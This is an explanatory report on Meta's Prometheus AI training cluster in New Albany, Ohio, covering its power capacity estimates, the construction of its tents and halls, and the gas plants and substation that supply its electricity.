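# Prometheus: Meta's gigawatt-scale AI training cluster at New Albany, Ohio

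## The New Albany campus and the 2025 plan for a one-gigawatt cluster

Prometheus is a computing cluster that Meta is building in New Albany, Ohio, a suburb of Columbus, to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced it in July 2025 and promised it for 2026. Meta (2025) described a one-gigawatt cluster housed in several of the company's ordinary data centers, some weatherproof tents, and nearby facilities that belong to other companies. Part of the cluster was running by October 2026, when the computers in operation could draw about 471 megawatts, according to *Meta Prometheus*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large AI data centers.

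### Chips, clusters and gigawatts

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary server's central processor (CPU) is poor at this. A graphics processing unit (GPU) works on whole vectors and matrices at once, and Meta says it is orders of magnitude better at the task.

A training cluster is a large set of GPUs on a network fast enough for them to train one model together. The GPUs usually work in step, so one slow GPU holds up the rest and one failure can stop the whole job. By contrast, if a web server fails while loading someone's photos, another server can take the request.

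Meta's clusters quickly outgrew its buildings. When large language models took off in 2022, the company had clusters of about 4,000 GPUs, and a typical training job used 128 of them. In late 2023 it built two clusters of 24,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip, and sized each to use all the power in one data center building, typically a few tens of megawatts. Meta then emptied five working data centers and filled them with 129,000 H100s. Prometheus needs a gigawatt, far more than even a full group of Meta buildings can supply, so it has to extend over several kinds of building and beyond Meta's property.

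Companies describe these clusters by their power because electricity often limits them. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. SiliconANGLE (2025) compares a gigawatt to the electricity use of roughly a million households.

The same data center can have two quite different power figures, however. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and the losses from converting electricity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates the two with a simple formula:

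facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power capacity to its IT power capacity, instead of a ratio of averages over a year. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon that run huge fleets of data centers, and 1.4 for most others, so a gigawatt of IT power needs 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts for the facility. If the gigawatt has to cover the whole facility, only about 710 to 830 megawatts reach the computers. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion and a gigawatt of facility power typically costs $30 billion.

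The GPUs get even less, about 41% of the facility's power, based on Epoch AI's estimates for data centers with Nvidia's GB200 systems. Epoch AI estimates that a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the facility draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. The facility therefore draws about 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs.

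These figures describe capacity. Actual consumption is lower because equipment sits idle or needs maintenance, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity.

Power is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI therefore converts different types of chips into H100-equivalents. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in training, and divides by the H100's speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had only about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

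The unit measures what the chips could do at full speed, and a slow network or frequent failures can leave much of that unused. Epoch AI seldom knows how many chips a site holds, so it usually estimates computing capacity from IT power and a guess at the chip type. If the power estimate is wrong, the computing estimate will be wrong in the same direction.

### A campus for web traffic

Meta, then named Facebook, announced the New Albany data center on August 15, 2017. It planned to spend $750 million and open the center in 2019, according to Ohio State University's *Facebook Data Center coming to Columbus* (2017). DataCenterNews' *Facebook opens new data center in New Albany, Ohio* (2020) quotes the company as saying it broke ground in August 2017.

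The campus opened slightly late, after about two and a half years of construction. WOSU's public radio report *Facebook Opens Central Ohio Data Center, Plans Additional Investment* said on Thursday, February 6, 2020, that the site was serving traffic. The Associated Press's *Facebook's New Albany data center up and running* specified that the first two buildings went online that day.

Those two buildings had 450,000 square feet each, with 75,000 square feet of offices between them, according to New Albany Business' *Facebook Opens First Data Center, Announces More* (2020). From above they form an H, Meta's standard shape at the time. Outdoor air and evaporating water cooled them. By June 2020 a third building was under construction and Facebook had announced a fourth and fifth, for a total of 2.5 million square feet and $1 billion. Baxtel, a data center directory, lists all five.

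Meta has since acquired much more land. Acres' *Meta Expands Ohio Footprint* traced 1,345 acres in the county to Sidecat LLC, a Meta subsidiary, compared with 340 acres for the original campus. Sidecat bought 514 of those 1,345 acres in 2025, for more than $1.1 million an acre.

How much electricity the campus used before Prometheus is clear from Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025). Dividing each year's consumption by the number of hours gives the average load:

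| Year | Electricity used at New Albany (megawatt-hours) | Average load (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 270,000 | 31 |
| 2021 | 511,414 | 58 |
| 2022 | 702,694 | 80 |
| 2023 | 793,063 | 91 |
| 2024 | 521,217 | 59 |

These figures cover the total electricity use of buildings that Meta owns. They exclude any space it rented around New Albany, because Meta reports its leased data centers as a single company-wide total. At the company's average PUE of 1.08, computers would have used about 55 of the 59 megawatts in 2024.

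New Albany's electricity consumption fell by a third in 2024, the only drop among the sixteen Meta data center sites with figures for both years. Meta gave no reason. It may have been removing web servers to make room for AI chips. Meta emptied five data centers for its 129,000-chip cluster, and New Albany has five buildings. But Meta has never said where that cluster is, and its sites normally have five buildings, so this is weak evidence. The finished cluster also could not have run there at full load for much of 2024, since 129,000 H100s alone draw 90 megawatts at up to 700 watts each.

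If the planned gigawatt covers the whole facility and average power use falls in Epoch AI's usual range, Prometheus would consume 5.3 to 7 million megawatt-hours a year, or ten to thirteen times what the campus used in 2024.

### What SemiAnalysis reported in July 2025

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers, published the first detailed description of the plan on July 11, 2025. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) argued that Meta had fallen behind the leading AI companies and that Zuckerberg had identified two shortages, talent and compute. Meta had lost its lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Meta's response, Llama 4, had gone badly, and they judged its largest version, Behemoth, a failure.

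Their explanation of that failure only partly supports the case for a bigger cluster. They blamed four things:

- Behemoth processed long texts in fixed blocks, so that words at the start of a block lost access to what came before. This hurt long chains of reasoning.
- Meta changed partway through training how the model assigned work among its specialized parts.
- It also switched to data from its own web crawler in the middle of the run and struggled to clean them.
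- The team had competing research directions and nobody to choose between them.

None of these is a lack of chips, and the evidence for a compute shortage concerns Meta's priorities in using them. Meta had told investors in early 2025 that most of its capital spending supported the core business, mainly advertising and recommendations. In a July 17 interview, Jeremie Ontiveros, who co-wrote the report, similarly said that Meta owned plenty of GPUs but had assigned them elsewhere, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *SemiAnalysis on Meta's Project Prometheus* (2025). Talent and compute were also connected, since Meta was offering researchers around $200 million over four years and part of its pitch was how much computing each would get.

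Meta also wanted to build faster. In 2024 it abandoned the H-shaped design it had used for about a decade and replaced it with one made for AI. The H-shaped buildings were very efficient but took roughly two years to construct, by Ontiveros's estimate. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put together a large cluster in Memphis in 122 days. In 2025 Meta changed its design again and began to put GPUs in tents, with prefabricated power and cooling equipment.

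Patel and colleagues called the approach at New Albany an "all of the above" strategy and listed five parts. The evidence varied a good deal from part to part.

| Part of the strategy | What SemiAnalysis described | What the claim rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own campus | Tents going up at New Albany, with no backup generators | Satellite images from early July 2025 |
| Leased buildings | More capacity leased in advance in late 2024 than at any comparable company, mostly in Ohio | The firm's own data center model |
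| AI-optimized designs | New building types in place of the H shape | Satellite images and the firm's model |
| Training across campuses | All the sites on one high-speed network | The firm's belief, with no source given |
| Onsite gas power | Two 200-megawatt plants, built with the pipeline company Williams | A detailed equipment list for the first plant |

The images are the strongest of this evidence, because anyone can buy pictures of the same ground and look for the same tents. But they can't show what a building contains or whether its computers work with those next door. The claim about a single network is the weakest of the five and the most important, because without that network Prometheus would be a group of neighboring data centers rather than a training cluster. Public filings offer a separate check on what is known about the gas plants.

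The firm's forecasts also rely on its model, including its forecast that Meta's training compute would come to rival OpenAI's. SemiAnalysis sells the model to subscribers, and outsiders have little way to test its inputs. The name "Prometheus" came from unnamed people in Meta's infrastructure organization. Zuckerberg confirmed it three days later, which is some reason to think the firm had sources inside the company.

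Patel and colleagues saw no diesel generators beside the tents in the images and suggested that Meta might need to shut down some work on the hottest days of summer, when the grid is under strain. If so, the full gigawatt would be available for most of the year but not when electricity is scarcest.

### Zuckerberg's announcement

On July 14, 2025, Zuckerberg announced the cluster on Meta's social network Threads. "We're calling the first one Prometheus and it's coming online in '26," he wrote, as quoted in TweakTown's *Zuckerberg confirms multiple GW AI clusters*. He promised to spend "hundreds of billions of dollars" on computing and named a second cluster, Hyperion, that could grow to five gigawatts over several years. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025) identified Prometheus as the Ohio project. Like SemiAnalysis, Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg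 says Meta's first AI supercluster will go online next year* linked the spending to the poor reception of Llama 4.

The one-gigawatt figure in Zuckerberg's announcement of Prometheus came from an outside firm's estimate. He cited SemiAnalysis for the claim that Meta was on track to be the first lab with a "1GW+ supercluster". TechRadar's *Meta unveils new plans for multi-gigawatt datacenter clusters the size of Manhattan* quotes the sentence. He also introduced Prometheus as the first of "several multi-GW clusters", which SiliconANGLE took to mean that it would consume multiple gigawatts. Meta adopted the one-gigawatt figure in September 2025, when its engineers described Prometheus as "a 1-gigawatt cluster".

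Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta's engineers specified whether their gigawatt meant IT power or facility power. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the July 17 interview, Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis forecast one gigawatt by the end of 2026, measured at the servers, which is the more demanding definition. He compared this with about 880 megawatts for Stargate, OpenAI's rival project. Meta's expected lead depended on measuring at the servers, because a gigawatt of facility power would leave less than 880 megawatts for its computers under either of Epoch AI's usual assumptions.

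Meta was not the first to reach one gigawatt. Epoch AI's directory now ranks Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first. That site serves the AI company Anthropic and has 1,037 megawatts of IT power.

By July 2026, the planned size of Prometheus had grown from about one gigawatt to more than three, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), SemiAnalysis's follow-up a year later. This expansion makes it easy to confuse progress on the original gigawatt with progress on the additions.

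"Online" is just as vague. Ontiveros expected the first GPUs in Ohio to be ready for training in the third quarter of 2025, so if "online" means one working building, Meta could have met its target before 2026. Running a full gigawatt of servers by December 31, 2026 would be much harder, and harder still if they all had to be able to train one model together.

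## What satellite images, permits and drone video show of the buildings

Anyone can follow the construction of Prometheus without Meta's help. New Albany publishes a monthly list of commercial buildings in progress, satellite companies sell pictures of the site, and drone video from August and September 2026 shows the roofs of the buildings and the gas plants beside them.

### The tents

Meta calls its tents "rapid deployment structures". They are long rectangular buildings with an aluminum frame, a pitched roof and a covering of waterproof, puncture-proof fabric, according to Fast Company. The City of New Albany's (2026) list for December 2025 includes nine Meta buildings of exactly 125,996 square feet each, five on Beech Road and four to the north on Green Chapel Road. The word "tent" doesn't appear in the list, but the identical floor areas suggest one standard design.

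Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the lack of backup diesel generators as a deliberate choice to give up redundancy for speed. Without the diesels that a conventional data center would start, a tent loses power when its supply fails. This matters less for training than for serving Instagram, because a training run can resume from its last saved copy, though each outage still wastes time on very expensive chips. By March 2026 there were batteries near the southern gas plant, but they may not be able to keep the tents running through an outage. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* reports that Tesla batteries replaced some of the diesel generators intended for starting the plant from cold.

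Only part of the cluster is in tents. A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider this in July 2025, Quartz reported, and described the tents as a way to add capacity. Epoch AI estimates that tents held 22% of the computing power in operation at the end of August 2026, and that they would hold 45% if all 18 tents and the other planned buildings were running.

### How much time the tents saved

Estimates of the time saved vary widely. Zuckerberg contrasted the tents with concrete buildings that take four years, while Data Centre Magazine gives 18 to 24 months for a conventional data center. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers, found that Meta's first five buildings in New Albany took two to three years each. According to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, the tents cut the time to build computing capacity in half. A tent takes three months, according to the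 headline of Tom's Hardware's *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers*.

The city's start dates and Epoch AI's opening dates give a firmer estimate of construction time. Meta began two conventional halls on Beech Road in September 2023, and Epoch AI judged the first of its new halls to be operational 25 months later, in October 2025. Work on the southern tents began between March and August 2025. Epoch AI counted none of them as running in mid-May 2026 and four as running on August 31. Each of those four tents therefore took between nine and seventeen months to build and put into operation, which fits Cleanview's "half" much better than it fits three months.

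Building the shell takes about three months. The city says work on five large Meta structures on Green Chapel Road began between August and October 2025, and Epoch AI saw five finished roofs there by January 18, 2026. By the end of August all twelve northern tents looked complete, but they were not yet connected to their power plants, and Meta lost much of the time it had saved on construction.

The leased buildings are taking longer to build. Vantage started building its three halls in October 2024, January 2025 and March 2025. Epoch AI expects them to open between January and July 2027, each a little over two years after its construction began.

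Meta started five tents of about 125,000 square feet each in April and June 2025. Cleanview cites city permits but gives the dates as "between April and June of 2026", a year too late. The City of New Albany's *Community Development Department Monthly Report July 2025* (2025) already lists exactly five Meta structures with start dates in April and June 2025 and an average size of 124,000 square feet. SemiAnalysis also published satellite images of the tents that July.

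### How Epoch AI estimates power from above

Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company statements. The images show when a site's land is cleared, its roofs are finished and its cooling equipment is in place. Permits can give the number and size of the generators.

Cooling equipment is the main clue to power. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a building needs enough cooling to match. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which lets it estimate a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

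IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity depend on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Google data center in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven towers, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. But it once got a badly wrong estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Its entry for Prometheus lists the type of cooling as unknown, so there is some risk of a similar mistake.

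Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Prometheus, which it estimates at 471 megawatts, this means a range of 336 to 659 megawatts.

It's also hard to tell from above when a building starts operating. Epoch AI judged that Building 1 was operational in October 2025 because little construction remained and there were cars in the main parking lot. City records fit this reasonably well. By December, one of Meta's two new conventional halls had a partial occupancy permit and the other was still under construction. For Building 4, Epoch AI assumed its usual delay between a finished roof and an operational data center.

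These judgments can change the total a lot. In June 2026 Epoch AI ranked Prometheus as the largest AI data center in the world by computing capacity, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents on May 28. Epoch's current entry lists 419,000 for May and describes the southern tents as structurally complete but not operational. By the lower figure, Prometheus was well behind Amazon's New Carlisle site, which had 690,000.

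Older power figures can also be misleading because they may refer to facility power, which is typically about 1.3 times IT power. beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a press report that gives Epoch AI's figure for Prometheus as 691 megawatts. This is probably facility power, which Epoch AI tracked when it launched its directory.

### From 76 to 471 megawatts

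Epoch AI's entry, last updated on October 2, 2026, numbers the buildings from 1 to 27. The first three rows below are its estimates from images or video, and the rest are projections.

| Date | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | What opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | 76 | 87,000 | Building 1 |
| January 18, 2026 | 368 | 419,000 | Rest of Buildings 1–6 |
| August 31, 2026 | 471 | 536,000 | Four southern tents (7–10) |
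| November 30, 2026 | 676 | 770,000 | Two southern tents (11–12) and six northern tents (16–21) |
| January 15, 2027 | 740 | 843,000 | First Vantage hall (13) |
| April 15, 2027 | 804 | 916,000 | Second Vantage hall (14) |
| July 14, 2027 | 868 | 989,000 | Third Vantage hall (15) |
| Third quarter of 2028 | 1,022 | 1,164,000 | Last six northern tents (22–27) |

The final total is easy to reconstruct. Buildings 1–6 have 368 megawatts between them, each Vantage hall adds 64, and each tent adds about 25.7:

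368 + (3 × 64) + (18 × 25.7) ≈ 1,022 megawatts

To estimate computing capacity, Epoch AI assumes that the site uses Nvidia B300 chips, which gives about 1,140 H100-equivalents per megawatt. It estimates the cost at $17.8 billion for the part running in August and $38.7 billion for the full site.

The figure for the tents seems to come from the capacity of the gas plants rather than from the tents' own cooling equipment. The southern plant can deliver 200 megawatts to six tents, or 33.3 megawatts each. Dividing this by 1.3, the typical ratio of facility power to IT power, gives 25.6 megawatts of IT power per tent. Epoch AI adds 26 megawatts for a Meta building of similar dimensions in Temple, Texas. This partly supports the figure, but provides little support if Epoch AI reused its New Albany estimate there.

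Under these projections, Prometheus would reach a gigawatt of IT power in the third quarter of 2028. It would reach a gigawatt of facility power sooner, in January 2027 if the facility draws 1.4 times as much power as the computers, or in July 2027 if it draws 1.2 times as much.

The 2028 date is deliberately conservative. Epoch AI assumes that the last six tents, which already looked complete in August 2026, will not open until a third gas plant is ready. They could open earlier if Meta found another source of power.

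The November 2026 projection depends on the first two gas plants both being fully operational. Epoch AI took the date from documents that gave various times in late 2026. Drone video from August 19 showed no turbines running at the northern plant, only three small diesel generators. By September 8 the plant had a full set of turbines in place, but they still weren't running.

Epoch AI has added no newer observation of the site to its entry since then. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of changes to the directory, shows no change for Prometheus between October 19 and November 6. Projections seem to become current figures when their dates arrive. The log shows an increase to 824 megawatts for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, on November 1, the completion date that Epoch AI had projected in June. If the directory shows 676 megawatts for Prometheus after November 30, this won't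 necessarily mean that anyone has seen the additional tents running.

### Four warm roofs

The best evidence that any tents are running is an infrared video that RAAD's drone took on August 31, 2026. The roof vents were bright on Buildings 7–10 but not on Buildings 11 and 12. Turbines with a combined nameplate capacity of 138.8 megawatts appeared to be running at the neighboring gas plant, Socrates South.

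Epoch AI divided 138.8 megawatts by the plant's 200 megawatts and got 69%, close to the 67% of tents with warm vents. It took this agreement as evidence that four tents were operational.

The plant's 200 megawatts are the output it can guarantee with some units out of service, and also the most that Ohio's power siting board allows it to deliver. Measured AI puts its nameplate capacity at 307.5 megawatts, based on the equipment list. Epoch AI therefore divided the nameplate capacity of the running turbines by the permitted output of the whole plant. Using nameplate capacity for both gives 45%, which doesn't match four tents out of six.

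If six tents need 200 megawatts at full load, four need about 133. The running turbines, rated at 138.8 megawatts, could supply that only at almost full output. Gas turbines produce less in hot weather, and the whole plant's output falls from 307.5 to 258 megawatts at 95°F. With the same proportional loss, the running turbines could have supplied only about 116 megawatts on a day that hot. A plant with no grid connection also needs spare capacity for sudden changes in load.

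The turbines are consistent with four working tents, but they don't show that the tents were using their full capacity. They also can't confirm the estimate of 25.7 megawatts per tent if Epoch AI derived it from the plant's 200 megawatts.

The warm vents are stronger evidence because they don't depend on this arithmetic. Something inside four of the six tents was producing a lot of heat, far more than anything in the other two. The video can't show how many chips were inside or whether they were training a model.

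### How many buildings, and how many gigawatts

Different sources count different sets of buildings:

- Epoch AI has 27 buildings in New Albany's business park: 18 tents, three Vantage halls, and six other buildings that include Meta's new conventional halls and at least one QTS building. It leaves out Meta's original five buildings.
- Kan and colleagues also have 27, but on six campuses, one of which is 75 to 80 kilometers from the others. Their 27 can't be the same as Epoch AI's.
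- Measured AI has 12 on Meta's Beech Road campus alone, made up of the original five buildings and seven tents.

The last count is probably wrong. Measured AI gives the seven tents a total of 1.3 million square feet, but seven tents of the standard size would have only about 880,000. Meta's two new conventional halls and the five Beech Road structures (125,996 square feet each) add up to 1.295 million, so Measured AI may have counted the halls as tents.

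The boundary also matters for Kan and colleagues' claim that Prometheus has grown to more than three gigawatts. They wrote in July 2026 that Meta had just under a gigawatt under construction there, so most of the expansion must have been at the planning stage.

Epoch AI's projected total is a third of Kan and colleagues'. Epoch counts a planned data center only after construction has started, and its New Albany entry doesn't cover a campus 75 kilometers away. Kan and colleagues don't specify whether their gigawatts are IT power or facility power, but that distinction could explain only some of the difference, not nearly all of it.

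Meta has room to expand, since it owns another 801 acres of undeveloped land in central Ohio by Measured AI's count. The plan for three gigawatts may well be real, but outsiders can't yet confirm it from the buildings.

### The race to a gigawatt

Amazon's New Carlisle site reached one gigawatt before Prometheus, and two other sites also have more capacity than Prometheus. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, ranks xAI's Colossus 2 second with 946 megawatts of IT power and Stargate Abilene third with 824. Prometheus has 471 megawatts, about half as much as Colossus 2.

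Epoch AI raised its estimate of New Carlisle's IT power from 910 to 1,037 megawatts on October 19, putting the site above a gigawatt. The site's facility power had passed a gigawatt earlier. Tech Jack Solutions reported in May 2026 that Epoch AI's figure for the site was 1.1 gigawatts, which is what 910 megawatts of IT power would need if facility power were 1.2 times IT power.

The order changes when the sites are ranked by computing capacity. Stargate Abilene has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and New Carlisle has 818,000, although New Carlisle has more power. Prometheus has less computing capacity than either.

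Errors in Epoch AI's estimates are unlikely to change how Prometheus ranks against New Carlisle. If the estimate for Prometheus were too low by a factor of 1.4 and the one for New Carlisle too high by the same factor, Prometheus would have 659 megawatts, still less than New Carlisle's 741.

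## What the filings show about the power supply

By the end of August 2026 Meta had put up twelve tents in the north of New Albany, but Epoch AI judged that they did not yet have electricity. Most of their power is supposed to come from gas plants that serve no other customers. The Ohio Power Siting Board, which rules on large power plants in the state, has approved three of them. Williams builds and runs the plants, and has given its investors dates and costs for them.

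### Why Meta turned to onsite gas

Meta needed power quickly. PJM, which operates the grid in Ohio and much of the eastern United States, has to study each new power plant before it can connect, and the queue is long. *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity* (Fisher and Abi-Nader, 2026) puts the typical permitting time for a gas project at 7.4 years and reports that no gas plant above 100 megawatts that joined the queue since 2018 was running by early 2026. A plant that never connects to the grid can skip the queue. Socrates South, the first of Meta's plants, started up about 17 months after its first filing in March 2025. Permitting took about three months and construction about 14.

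Fisher and Abi-Nader campaign for off-grid power, and their comparison makes it look better than it should. The 7.4 years apply to plants that would sell electricity to the grid, whereas Meta wanted to buy it. Meta also arranged up to 250 megawatts from the grid fairly quickly, but only because a nearby substation meant for Intel was idle.

The siting board also moved quickly. *PUCO Chair French Senate Energy Presentation*, by the board's chair, lists Socrates South as a 90-day accelerated application and Socrates North as a full application, which takes 195 days.

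### How Socrates South runs without a grid

An ordinary data center draws on hundreds of power plants through the grid, so it hardly matters if one of them fails. Socrates South has no such backup, so its own machines have to match the tents' demand from second to second. If they fall too far short, the tents lose power.

Williams therefore used 30 fairly small generators instead of one or two large ones. Measured AI lists them:

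| Equipment | Units | Megawatts each | Total megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 250 turbine | 3 | 23 | 69 |
| Solar Titan 130 turbine | 9 | 17 | 153 |
| Siemens SGT-400 turbine | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| Caterpillar G3520 piston engine | 15 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| **Whole plant** | **30** | | **307.5** |

The siting board's 200-megawatt cap is about two-thirds of this nameplate total. Part of the difference allows for heat. Hot air is thinner, so a turbine takes in less of it, and the plant's output falls to 258 megawatts at 95°F.

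The rest is mostly spare capacity. Engineers call the design N+1+1, meaning enough units to carry the load plus two in reserve. If heat affects all the machines equally, a Titan 250 produces about 19.3 megawatts at 95°F. With two of these, the largest units, out of service, the plant would have:

258 − (2 × 19.3) ≈ 219 megawatts

That leaves 19 megawatts above the firm rating, almost exactly the output of one more Titan 250. Some of it probably powers the plant's own equipment, since the cap applies to net output. Even so, the 200-megawatt rating looks cautious.

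Other equipment lists differ slightly. Global Energy Monitor's *Socrates South Power Generation Project* lists only two Titan 250s, but its unit numbers jump from P024 to P026, so one is probably missing. Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)* lists the same 30 machines as Measured AI and also gives a total of 258 megawatts, although its figures for the individual types add up to 276.

Gas comes through two 24-inch pipelines. Williams owns one of them, the 17.9-mile Aristotle South. The second is valuable because a plant with no grid connection has no backup if its fuel stops.

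Turbines need electricity to start, and most plants take it from the grid. Williams planned to use eight 500-kilowatt diesel generators for this, but batteries later replaced some of them. Cleanview counted 45 battery containers at each of the first two plants and estimated their output at 86 megawatts per plant, assuming they are the same model that Meta uses at Bowling Green, Ohio. That is more than twenty times what the eight diesel generators could produce, so the batteries must be for more than starting the turbines. They can also cover sudden changes in demand, which are common in AI training, and keep the power on while another generator starts.

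### Cost and contract

Socrates South and North were expected to cost $1.6 billion together, according to Power Magazine's *New 200-MW Gas-Fired Plant in Ohio Will Power Meta Data Center*. Measured AI gives roughly the same sum for South alone, which is probably a mistake. Zacks, an investment research firm, later reported that Williams had expanded the project by about $400 million, to $2 billion, or $5 million per megawatt of firm capacity. Williams (2026) announced in August that it had finished the first phase within budget, but didn't specify whether it meant the original budget or the larger one.

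Meta has a ten-year fixed-price contract for 440 megawatts from the two plants, according to Industrial Info's *Williams grows legacy pipeline business and new power initiative*. Cleanview adds that Meta can extend the contract. The 440 megawatts is 40 more than the siting board allows the plants to deliver, and the board's approvals don't explain the difference.

In July 2026, a group led by Blackstone Credit & Insurance agreed to invest $5.34 billion for a 49% share of five Williams power projects in Ohio, including all the Socrates plants, as Marcellus Drilling News' *Williams Sells 49% of Five Ohio Gas-Fired Power Plants for $5.34B* (2026) reported. Meta thus avoids paying for construction upfront. Williams and its partners take the risk of owning plants with no other customer and no grid connection if Meta leaves after ten years.

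### Is the gas on schedule?

| Plant | Permitted or proposed output (megawatts) | Approval | Planned start | Latest status or target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates South | 200 | June 9, 2025 | Q3 2026 | In service since about the end of July 2026 |
| Socrates North | 200 | September 18, 2025 | Q3 or Q4 2026 | Q4 2026 |
| Socrates the Younger | 250 | June 2026 | Q3 2028 | Unchanged |
| Neo | 500 | None by early October 2026 | Q2 2028 | Unchanged |

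Socrates South entered service on time. On Williams's August 2026 earnings call, chief executive Chad Zamarin said the plant had started service the week before and was delivering 200 megawatts (Williams, 2026). The 200 megawatts is probably the plant's capacity, not its output at the time, because only some of its turbines seemed to be running in the drone video of August 31.

In August 2026, Williams expected to finish Socrates North in the fourth quarter. That is at most one quarter late, depending on which of Williams' target dates is the baseline. Williams' *Socrates Power Solution Facilities*, an undated web page, gave the third and fourth quarters of 2026 for the two plants. Williams' *Socrates North and South Power Solution* (2025), a fact sheet from August 2025, gave the third quarter of 2026 for both. A December finish would leave Meta very little time to get six tents running before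 the end of the year.

The third plant, Socrates the Younger, will be on 109 acres at Clover Valley and Harrison Roads. Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026) reported that the board approved 250 megawatts of gas generation with 36 conditions. Williams planned to start construction in the third quarter of 2026 and begin operating two years later, according to NoticeRegistry's *Notice of Proposed Major Utility Facility*.

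Sources differ on the project's size. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Williams bets on pipeline expansions as it lifts 2026 profit outlook* reported that Williams told investors the project would have 340 megawatts and cost about $1.3 billion. The larger figure may be the nameplate capacity. The battery figures are harder to reconcile. Knox Pages gives 116 megawatts, while the legal notice gives 339, enough to run for two hours at full output.

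A fourth plant, Neo, would be larger than any of these. *Neo Power Generation Facility* (Herrnstein, Borchers and Parram, 2026), a letter written for Williams's subsidiary, proposes 500 megawatts of gas generation and 260 megawatts of batteries. The letter doesn't name a customer, but *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board* (Becker, 2026), a campaign appeal against the plant, says that Neo is for Prometheus. Neo's schedule allows little more than a year from the start of construction to operation, compared with two years for Socrates the Younger, which is half the size.

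### The substation built for Intel

Meta also has a deal with AEP Ohio, the local electric utility. AEP Ohio had built the Green Chapel substation for two Intel chip factories, but Intel slowed their construction. In November 2025, AEP Ohio and a Meta affiliate asked state regulators to let Meta use the substation from January 1, 2026, through the end of 2028, according to WYSU's *Meta wants to draw power for unused New Albany electrical substation* (2025). Intel supported the proposal because the power would be available again before its factories needed it.

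Under the terms given in Measured AI, Meta could draw 120 megawatts by March 2026 and 250 megawatts from April, over four temporary lines that it pays to install and later remove. AEP Ohio's data center tariff also requires Meta to pay for at least 85% of the contracted capacity, or 212.5 of the 250 megawatts, however little it uses.

The minimum payment protects other customers if a data center requests more power than it uses. Green Chapel, which cost about $85 million, illustrates the problem, though it involved a chip factory. AEP Ohio says all its customers would have paid for it through their rates. Under the agreement, Meta's charges are meant to cover the full cost in three years.

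It's less clear when the power started to flow, or to which buildings. Measured AI's article, which includes satellite imagery from May 2026, describes AEP Ohio as still building the lines. The substation is next to Meta's land on Green Chapel Road, where some of the northern tents stand. Six tents need about 200 megawatts, so the substation could power all six without a gas plant. If Meta uses it that way, the last six tents could open well before Epoch AI's conservative date of 2028.

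### Supply and demand

The table compares the gas plants and Green Chapel with Epoch AI's estimates of the cluster's IT power, converted to facility power using Epoch AI's usual ratios of 1.2 to 1.4. All figures are in megawatts.

| Date | Gas plants | Green Chapel, at most | Total | IT power | Facility power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2026 | 200 | 250 | 450 | 471 | 565–659 |
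| End of 2026, if North is running | 400 | 250 | 650 | 676 | 811–946 |
| Late 2028, with Socrates the Younger | 650 | 250 | 900 | 1,022 | 1,226–1,431 |
| Early 2029, if the Green Chapel deal ends | 650 | 0 | 650 | 1,022 | 1,226–1,431 |

The four known power sources fall short on every date and can't support a gigawatt of computers by themselves. In late 2028, Meta would need another 330 to 530 megawatts from ordinary grid connections. Prometheus may still have enough power. Cleanview notes that other buildings on Meta's campus have grid connections, and the leased buildings presumably have their own, but the capacity of these connections isn't public.

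Socrates the Younger may replace Green Chapel rather than add to it. Both supply 250 megawatts over 34.5-kilovolt lines, and the Socrates the Younger plant should open a few months before the Green Chapel substation deal expires. Neither Meta nor Williams has confirmed this, but if it's right, Meta will have no more power from these sources in 2029 than at the end of 2026.

Neo would add 500 megawatts, bringing the total to 1,400 megawatts in late 2028. That is still less than half of the three gigawatts SemiAnalysis gives for the expanded plan.

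### Who counts the emissions

Socrates South could emit up to 1,514,024 tons of CO2-equivalent a year, according to Measured AI. CO2-equivalent counts all greenhouse gases together, weighted by their warming effect. Socrates North has the same equipment, so together they could emit about three million tons a year.

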